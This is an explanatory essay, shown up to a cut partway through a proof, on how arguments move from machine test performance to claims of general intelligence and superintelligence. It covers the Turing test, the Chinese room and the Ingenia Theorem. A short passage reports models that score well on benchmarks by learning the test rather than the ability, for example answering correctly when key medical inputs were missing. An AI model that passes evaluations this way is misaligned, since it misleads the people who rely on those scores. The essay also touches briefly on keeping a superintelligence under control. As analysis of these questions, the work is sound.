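# Inferences Between Machine and Human Intelligence, and What They Show About Superintelligence

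## The claims and the steps between them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of any human. Nobody has one to study, so people have to reason from the minds and machines they know about whether it could exist and what it would do. Some reason from machines to minds, arguing that a machine thinks as people do because it does what people do. Others reason from minds to machines and conclude that a machine cannot surpass people because it lacks something they have. Both kinds of argument often combine several claims in one sentence.

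IQ tests give a simple example. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can score above the human average on these tests. An enthusiast may reason that such a model passes our tests, so it reasons as we do, so a bigger one will out-think us, and then we will be in trouble. This inference has five steps.

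1. A machine matches people on a task.
2. It uses the ability that people use for that task.
3. It has general intelligence.
4. More of the same (a larger machine, more data, more computing power) yields superintelligence.
5. The superintelligence would have certain aims, and would be dangerous because of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the machine's test score but reject the enthusiast's inference from it to wider abilities. In people, skill at IQ puzzles may go together with a wider set of abilities, which is why a psychologist can learn something about a person from a short test. But that link, so far as it holds, is a fact about humans. A machine that acquired its puzzle skill differently may lack the other abilities. Its score is a measure of performance, and not necessarily of competence, the wider ability that the tester hoped to measure.

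### The reverse argument

The argument from minds to machines is shorter: people have some feature F and machines lack it, so superintelligence is impossible, distant, or harmless. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) reviews several candidates for F. In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even if engineers did emulate a human brain, the emulation would not necessarily have a mind.

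All of these need a further premise, that F is necessary for whatever the conclusion denies, so the premise changes with the conclusion. Concluding that superintelligence is impossible requires showing that no machine could outperform people without F and that no machine could ever acquire F. Concluding that it is distant requires showing only that F is necessary and hard to build. Concluding that it is harmless requires showing instead that a machine without F could not do much damage.

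Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. He answers Dreyfus and Penrose by noting that both allow the brain to be a physical mechanism of some kind, so builders could in principle use the same mechanism, computational or not. This second reply defeats the claim that such machines are impossible but does little against the claim that they are distant, since an engineer who first had to master an unknown quantum process in the brain might need a very long time.

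In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the premise that machines cannot think, but he does not conclude that they are harmless. The danger he describes is that people will hand authority to machines that are "basically clueless". On this view, the lack of F is part of the problem.

### Human-level, humanlike, general, superintelligent

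Much of the confusion comes from two similar words, "human-level" and "humanlike". A machine is human-level if it performs as well as people on a stated set of tasks, by whatever method. It is humanlike if it works the way people do, with similar concepts, processes and errors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make nearly the same distinction. They call intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people act, and inwardly familiar if the same mechanisms produce the action.

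The phrase "a stated set of tasks" matters because a claim that a machine is "human-level" is incomplete until somebody lists the tasks. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a system earns the label "AI" only by doing something that previously only people could do, or by doing anything people can do. Bender concludes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. One can take this as a warning to specify the tasks without giving up the term.

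General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later put the scene into a novel. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence, and most writers add that it must be at least human-level on most cognitive tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Google DeepMind's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which a machine could meet without being humanlike at all.

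The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a slightly weaker definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that beats everyone at mathematics and biology but cannot follow a conversation meets neither definition.

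These definitions require little about how a superintelligence works inside, as an earlier paper shows. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) allows it to be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. The paper excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and in many fields perform much worse than a single human brain.

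Good also gave an early example of step 4, the move from a capable machine to a superior one. Good (1962) reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and for a small further percentage could reach "the baby Newton and better". This reasoning works only if a lizard, a baby and Newton differ mainly in their amount of one quantity, an assumption that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model of intelligence. Good expected the machine, once educated, to design a better one, starting what he later named an "intelligence explosion".

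Good, one of the first people to predict superintelligence, kept step 4 separate from the danger in step 5. He thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive, and treated how it would behave as a different question. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes this condition, but many shorter quotations leave it out.

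### Chess without the chess player's ability

Chess programs show how a machine can match people at a task (step 1) without using the ability people use (step 2). Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research in the 1950s, made this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence* (1985), a lecture at two American naval colleges. There are some 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess, too many for any person or machine to work through. The strongest programs of the time, which played at master level, relied on speed and examined a million or more branches of the game tree (the diagram of possible moves and replies) before a move. Human masters seldom examined more than about 100, and played as well or better.

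Human masters made up for that ten-thousandfold difference by recognizing patterns. Simon estimated that a grandmaster knows at least 50,000 of them, each stored with a hint about what to do when it appears. The evidence came from a memory test in which grandmasters saw a position from a real game for ten seconds and could then replace 23 or more of its 25 pieces, while a good amateur replaced 6 or 7. When the experimenters arranged the same pieces at random, both replaced about 6. This suggests that the grandmasters' advantage came from knowing the patterns in real positions, since exceptional visual memory would have helped with both boards.

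*Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) quotes Simon telling an audience that programs "demonstrably do not play chess like human beings". Later programs such as Deep Blue still outplayed people, but could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

In chess, researchers could easily establish the difference in method because they could inspect the program and count the branches. Often, though, they see only the result. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with two sorting procedures. Bubble sort runs through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Both produce the same sorted list from the same jumbled one, so a person who sees only the jumbled and sorted lists cannot tell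 which procedure ran. For the same reason, a correct answer from a machine is poor evidence that it reached the answer as a person would.

A machine can also reason partly as humans do without having general intelligence. Simon's example of a humanlike reasoner was Caduceus, a program for diagnosing internal diseases. In the talk that Staples reported, Simon said it formed hypotheses, asked for tests to distinguish between them, and ruled some out as the evidence came in, much as a doctor does. The example gives some support to step 2, though two years later Simon added that such programs searched less selectively than human professionals and compensated with speed. It doesn't support step 3, because the program's skill was limited to diagnosis.

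### Thinking as computation

Much of the case for machine minds rests on computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can understand it as one. A computation is a procedure that transforms symbols by definite rules, and the same procedure can run on very different hardware. Van Rooij and colleagues give brains, computers, water pipes and groups of people as examples. If thinking is a computation, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could run a program that carries it out. In that sense, a machine mind is possible in principle.

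Simon held a strong version, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which says that a system can think if and only if it can read, write, store, relate and compare symbols and choose its next action based on the outcome. If the hypothesis is true, programmers can make computers think, and people think by processing symbols in the nervous system. Simon treated both as claims to test. Researchers would test the first by writing programs that handle tasks that require thought in people. They would test the second by writing programs that take the same steps and make the same mistakes as people, and comparing the programs with people in detail.

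Others regard the starting point as an assumption that nobody has justified. Bender traces it to the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues offered the "conjecture" that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender argues that by calling it a conjecture, they avoided having to support it, and then proceeded as though it were true.

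If computationalism is true, a suitable program exists, but computationalism includes no method for finding it and no estimate of the resources the search would need. Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism but argue that building a humanlike or human-level mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. Whether or not their proof succeeds, the two positions are consistent, so a person can accept computationalism without accepting that AGI or superintelligence is on its way.

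### Simon's two aims for AI

Simon's two tests match two aims he saw in the field. One was "getting computers to be smart and do smart things", so that people need not do them. The other was to use computers to simulate human beings and so find out how people work. A project can achieve either aim without the other. Dennett recalls an early division of labour in which engineers accepted any method that got the job done, while psychologists considered it a triumph when a program fell into recognisably human confusions.

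For some decades the same people often pursued both. *Psychology in Cognitive Science* (Gentner, 2010) recounts that two AI researchers and a psychologist who also worked in AI founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. Gentner counted authors in the first two issues of each decade from 1978. Psychologists rose from about a quarter of them in 1978 to over half in 2008, at the expense of the other disciplines. Two issues a decade is a small sample, but Pat Langley, who had built a program for scientific discovery with Simon, saw a similar separation from within AI. He complained that the AI community had come to believe the two fields "have little to offer each other" (quoted by van Rooij and colleagues).

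Contact has since resumed. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence*, in a leading psychology journal, describes psychologists using AI to model mental processes and researchers using psychological methods to analyse AI. But the separation affected how the machines were built. Dennett attributes the breakthroughs of his time largely to engineers who set aside what they thought they knew about human thought and mined large stores of data for patterns. When builders have not tried to copy a human ability, showing that the machine has it takes more than a good score.

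Good expected the two aims to converge again in an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that to design one, "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he guessed that people would build it in their own image. The definitions do not require this resemblance. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose argument Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up, calls it a mistake to assume that a machine must become indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary tasks before it can become superintelligent. People who wait for that stage as a warning might be caught off guard.

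Step 4 might therefore be reached without step 2, so we need to identify which step a piece of evidence bears on. If a machine solves puzzles differently from humans, that is evidence against step 2, the shared ability, but it does not settle whether larger machines of the same kind will surpass people. Evidence that a model makes the same kinds of mistakes as humans supports step 2, but is not by itself a reason to expect that a larger model will be superintelligent.

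## Philosophical arguments from behaviour to general intelligence

Since a machine can match people without working as they do, one might skip step 2, the claim of a shared ability, and infer general intelligence directly from the machine's behaviour. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues this way and concludes that current language models already have general intelligence. The four authors came from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, and developed the argument over a year of discussion at the University of California San Diego. Critics responded with both new objections and arguments that predate language models.

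### The argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks

The four informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. In the University of California's account of their work, Johnson explains that they require both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They set no exact threshold. In the passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

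The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We judge that other people understand algebra from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, because understanding explains this behaviour better than anything else would. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. In their view, general intelligence best explains how language models can converse, solve problems and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

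Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. At the Turing-test tier, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it performs at gold-medal level in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, writing before AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures later in 2026.

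They also argue that people demand things of machines that general intelligence does not require. It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. People have false memories and biases, so inventing facts does not disqualify a model. General intelligence also does not require working the way a human does or having a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Slow learning does not disqualify a model either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

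Several readers of Daily Nous found these replies too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet treat a demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. They could answer that moving one's limbs is not a "cognitive" task, but that answer depends heavily on the meaning of "cognitive", which they have not defined.

Will Conner challenged Chen and colleagues about goals. They concede that language models do not form their own goals, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, argued that new, open-ended situations do not come with goals, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out what is worth doing. This seems too strong. An engineer who works only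 on problems that other people assign can still be very intelligent if they can break a vague assignment into sensible smaller goals. Another contributor pointed out that recent reasoning models appear to break tasks down this way in the text they write before answering.

### The Turing test and GPT-4.5

The lowest tier takes its name from a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In the Imitation Game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to decide which is the woman. Turing suggested replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He separately predicted what machines would manage by around 2000. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, identifies that prediction as the source of the five minutes and 70% that many people remember as the test's pass mark.

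Chen and colleagues were writing after a study at their own university by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* comment). Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then picked which one was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games and the real person in the other 27%. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

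A perfect imitation of a person would win about half the time, so a score of 73% is odd. It suggests that the judges had some idea of how humans chat, and that the program matched it better than the humans did. The program's instructions had a large effect. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when prompted to adopt a persona. In earlier work by the same researchers, GPT-4 passed in only 49.7% of games even with its best prompt, against 66% for human participants. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that the right prompts bring out the tone, directness, humour and fallibility of a person. Most of these are matters of manner, and a machine may do better in this test by hiding abilities such as instant long division.

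The result of a Turing test also depends on the judge. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user chatting with a program may judge it intelligent when an AI expert looking for weaknesses would not. Rapaport concludes that there are only various Turing-like tests, and that it would mean more if a system passed many of them before many judges. The 73% result therefore supports step 1 for one task, passing as a person in a short typed conversation, and the argument has to rely mostly on the expert tier.

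### Right answers without understanding

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, objects that something with no intelligence at all can produce the right output. A look-up table that listed a suitable reply for every possible typed conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says its size does not affect his point that intelligence cannot simply consist in producing the right output. His objection succeeds against a definition of intelligence as behaviour. It is much weaker against an inference to intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, because a table too large to exist is not a rival explanation of what any real machine does.

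Maudlin's other point is harder to answer. When we credit a person with understanding, we already know that the person has a human brain and is not reading the answers off a phone. Maudlin compares this to a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but who would need to look more closely after learning that many people had been making imitation apples. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce humanlike text changes what we can infer from that text. Chen and colleagues can accept this and still demand equal standards, since applying the same standard can lead to different conclusions when the background information differs.

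John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the most famous argument that a system can give correct answers without understanding anything. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the characters by their shape, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The answers are so good that the people outside believe a Chinese speaker is in the room, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

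A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules and do all the work mentally, and would still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that a second system would then be running in the person's head. The dispute has continued for over forty years because each side relies on an intuition that the other does not share.

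Rapaport thinks language models may well not be intelligent, but he holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent and act on its output. Chalmers similarly replies to Searle that behaviour is what changes the world. If general intelligence is an ability to reach goals in many situations, Searle's Chinese room has at least part of it, because it can answer whatever people ask it. Searle's argument, if it is sound, blocks the inference from behaviour to understanding but not the inference from behaviour to ability.

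In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about systems that learn from text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and cannot help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

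The story contains a prediction, that such a system will fail when it meets something new, and a claim about meaning, that it would not understand its own words even if it succeeded. The prediction has not held up well, since a current language model can give sensible advice about a bear. Such models train on the writing of millions of people, many of whom have described bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two correspondents to learn from. Companies now also train models on images and sound. None of this refutes the claim about meaning, which Bender and Koller could maintain however good the advice became. Chen and colleagues respond to a similar worry by arguing that a system need only be able to predict what would happen under different circumstances to have a model of the world. Ali Hasan observed on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument without answering it.

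Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs Leiter Reports, gave a real case that resembles the octopus example. He reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges publish opinions that cite facts and legal rules, but some also decide for policy or political reasons that they leave out. A model that learns from the opinions isn't exposed to those reasons. Another contributor replied that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant lawyer from another country who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake. But the example does show that a machine can learn everything in the written record of a skill and still lack part of the skill.

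### Whether people and language models are comparable black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter Nature published in reply, Vannacci (2026) attacked the comparison on which the inference depends. Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as two black boxes, systems that one can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious. Scientists do not yet fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. Engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In Vannacci's view, this principle already explains the models' behaviour, and intelligence adds nothing to the explanation. To establish machine intelligence, one would have to show that the known mechanism could not account for everything the system does.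 In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that a system can be complex without being mysterious.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) respond to the claim that a model is "just" a next-token predictor. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". That description is absurd, which shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system with abilities nobody would guess from the objective. They also point out that developers no longer train models on prediction alone, but also reward them for helpful and correct answers. They exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, from this criticism because those writers say what they think models lack.

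The reply exposes a gap in Vannacci's letter. "It predicts the next token" describes what designers trained a model to do and the form of its output, but not how the trained network arrives at a good prediction, which the designers understand much less well. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Programmers can trace a chess program's move through the positions it searched, but usually nobody can explain a language model's proof or diagnosis in that way.

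Vannacci's test is also too strict. If neuroscientists one day traced every human action to the firing of nerve cells, a known mechanism would fully explain human behaviour, and by this test people would no longer count as intelligent. It makes more sense to say that intelligence can consist of a mechanism. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison in answer to the complaint that language models cannot explain themselves. When people give reasons for an answer, they cannot report the brain activity that produced it either.

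The asymmetry in background knowledge that Maudlin also described remains. We know that a language model learned from an immense amount of human writing, so it may have answered a question correctly because it had seen a very similar one before. This explanation is rarely available when a person succeeds.

### Lists of tasks, and the word "superhuman"

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that Chen and colleagues never define what they claim to have found. Defining gold as a yellow metal would not help a miner tell it from pyrite. A list of tasks has the same fault, because a mere simulation of intelligence could perform them. Feser holds that skill in mathematics or language results from intelligence, whose essence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from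 one proposition to another.

Feser is right that a list of tasks is not a definition, but an inference to the best explanation does not need one. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic structure, because they had tests that pyrite failed. And if mathematical skill does come from intelligence, then finding the skill is some evidence of the intelligence. Feser rejects even this. He compares AI to stage magic, whose methods can only imitate real magic, however good the show. The comparison needs an independent reason to think that a computer's methods can only imitate intelligence. Feser takes his reason from Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that programs respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning, so his objection to the inference is only as strong as that argument.

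Because Chen and colleagues list their tasks, critics can check their claim task by task, which they can't do with a bare announcement. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

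In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about how such lists affect our idea of people. She describes a 2023 conference at which she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked whether she thought her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations. Vallor considers that view of the brain mistaken or incomplete, but respectable. She was shocked instead by the suggestion that human intelligence is only the completion of tasks. Aeroplanes and cheetahs are faster than human runners, but nobody calls them superhuman for that. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which excludes activities such as playing with one's child.

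Bengio's question is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that silicon rules out thought, but Vallor was objecting to the word. Her essay gives good reason to distinguish "human-level on these tasks" from "humanlike", and to avoid inferring that a machine which wins at the tasks has everything people value in themselves. It gives no reason to expect the machine to do worse at them. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI is dangerous in weapons and critical infrastructure. Chen and colleagues share her objection to economic definitions, complaining that industry leaders set standards by profitability and confuse these with intelligence.

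### How much a passed exam shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it possible to say how far background knowledge weakens the inference. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of ability after the exam = odds before × (chance of a pass with the ability ÷ chance of a pass without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It depends on how often candidates who lack the ability still pass, which cannot be worked out from the score alone. All the numbers below are invented for illustration. Each row starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the candidate has the ability.

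| Evidence | Chance of it with the ability | Chance of it without | Ratio | Probability of ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person passes the exam | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| A machine passes after training on similar exams | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A machine solves problems unlike any in its training | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Researchers find a general problem-solving mechanism inside it | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |

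The person and the machine in the top two rows have the same score, but the exam is much weaker evidence that the machine has the ability, because training on similar exams would often let it pass without the ability. The conclusion also depends on how probable the ability was before the exam, and Maudlin's point about a system's origins bears on that starting probability. Someone who gave a machine only a 10% chance of having the ability would raise that to about 14% after it passed the familiar exam.

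There is evidence that the problem in the second row is real. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another letter to Nature, report that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the testers changed the questions slightly. The models had probably learned something about the test, since they didn't need the evidence to get the diagnosis right.

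Chen and colleagues reply that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. If the tests are independent, it does: two passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 2.25, and ten would give more than 50. But if a model passed one exam because it had trained on similar material, it will probably pass the next nine in the same way, and those nine passes add very little evidence. A few high scores on varied tests can therefore be stronger evidence than many high scores on similar ones.

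Unseen problems raise the ratio because a machine without the ability is less likely to solve them. If the machine in the second row then solved the problems in the third, and the two results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 12 and the probability would rise from 60% to 92%. If a machine that started at even odds failed the unseen problems, the probability would fall to 18%. It is difficult to be sure that a problem is unseen. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports records that AI solutions to four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were first announced as new but were already in the literature.

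Experimenters can also reserve new versions of a situation for testing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes researchers who inferred a single underlying belief from some of a model's choices and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers changed the wording, the subject or both, and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the model's choices. For weaker models, the predictions became much worse. If the most capable models had merely reacted to familiar phrasing, the predictions for them should have worsened in a similar way. This is still evidence about behaviour, because the researchers inferred the belief from choices rather than finding it inside the network.

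Researchers can test the mechanism directly by looking inside the model. If they found that it answers sums by a procedure that works for any numbers, memorization would no longer be a good explanation of its success. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites studies that trace such procedures in language models, as well as a study with negative results on whether models form a coherent picture of the world. Each finding of this kind applies to one ability, so a mechanism for arithmetic shows little about legal judgement.

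### Which steps the argument reaches

Chen and colleagues establish step 1 for the tasks they list. Language models perform at or above human level in conversation, on olympiad problems and on many expert exams.

It does not reach step 2, and Chen and colleagues do not need it to, since they hold that intelligence can take an "alien" form. Anyone who takes their evidence as proof that models think as people do commits the ascription fallacy, which is to conclude from humanlike output alone that a system has the mental process that produces such output in people. Some evidence suggests that models do not think as people do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed on the final rating. But people became less confident or withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to give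 confident ratings even when the material included warnings about uncertainty.

The argument partly supports step 3. Chen and colleagues skip step 2, so they cannot rely on the link between abilities that lets a short exam show so much about a person. Testers therefore have to check a machine's generality directly, using many kinds of task and problems that are new to it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that beat people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the Nature comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. The case for yes is stronger when more of these abilities have been tested.

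Even if step 3 succeeded completely, it would not establish step 4, the move to superintelligence. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and the four say that a system can have the first without exceeding human abilities. *Turing cycles* objects that the term AGI blurs this distinction, because many people use it to mean superintelligence.

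## Attempts to prove that humanlike AI is out of reach

If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already have general intelligence, any proof that engineers cannot build it must contain a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues published such a proof, the Ingenia Theorem, in 2024 to support their claim that building a humanlike or human-level mind by machine learning is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that a program that does what people do may exist and run quickly, but hold that no feasible amount of learning would lead to it. This claim is weaker than some older ones. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, for instance, implies that no ordinary computer program could do what people do. Other sceptics hold that a suitable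 program would take too long to run, that current networks cannot represent it, or that thinking is not computation at all. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, reduce to the claim about learning.

### An engineer with perfect data

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can collect any number of examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real engineers train largely on text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what circumstances. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists and that every candidate program runs quickly, so the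 only difficulty is finding the right one. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

To turn this into mathematics, they write situations and behaviours as strings of binary digits (0s and 1s) and define a problem called AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia receives a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. The task is to find a description L<sub>A</sub>, of length at most K, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

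Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

when s is a random situation from D<sub>n</sub>. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The greatest number of binary digits in the description of a situation, used as a measure of its complexity |
| s and b | A situation and a behaviour |
| D | The probability distribution that generates pairs (s, b); D<sub>n</sub> is the version for situations of n digits |
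| B | All possible behaviours, which are the strings of m binary digits for some fixed m |
| B<sub>s</sub> | The behaviours that people might show in situation s, which are never all of B |
| A and A(s) | The algorithm, and its response to situation s |
| L<sub>A</sub> | The program that describes A, in a language that can express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices |
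| K | The greatest permitted length of the program, which represents the available computer memory |
| Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] | The probability that the algorithm's response is one that people might give |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability that the learning must have of producing such an algorithm |

The vertical bars mean "the number of behaviours in", so |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| is the probability that a randomly picked behaviour is humanlike. Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible". A quantity f(n) is non-negligible if, for some fixed power d, it is at least 1/n<sup>d</sup> for all large enough n. The margin may therefore shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast.

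This is a very low bar. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100 and both ε(n) and δ(n) equal 1/n, Dr. Ingenia needs only one attempt in 100 to yield a program that is humanlike 26% of the time.

### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists, and show how to use it to solve a second problem that has no fast solution. "Fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>.

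The second problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of pairs (x, y), in which x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k always works out y correctly from x.
2. No program of length at most k gets y right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>r</sup>, where r = n<sup>1−c</sup> and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

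The extra 1/2<sup>r</sup> shrinks quickly as n grows. If c is one half, it is about 0.1% when n is 100 and less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup> when n is 10,000. The task is, in effect, to decide whether some short program predicts perfectly or none does better than tossing a coin.

Telling such different cases apart is NP-hard, which follows from a result that Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a timetable to a list of constraints. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, even for computers that make random choices, but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia Theorem, like most results of this kind, depends on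 this assumption.

A fast learner for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each digit y as a behaviour. There are now two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run the learner on samples from the problem, which produces a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
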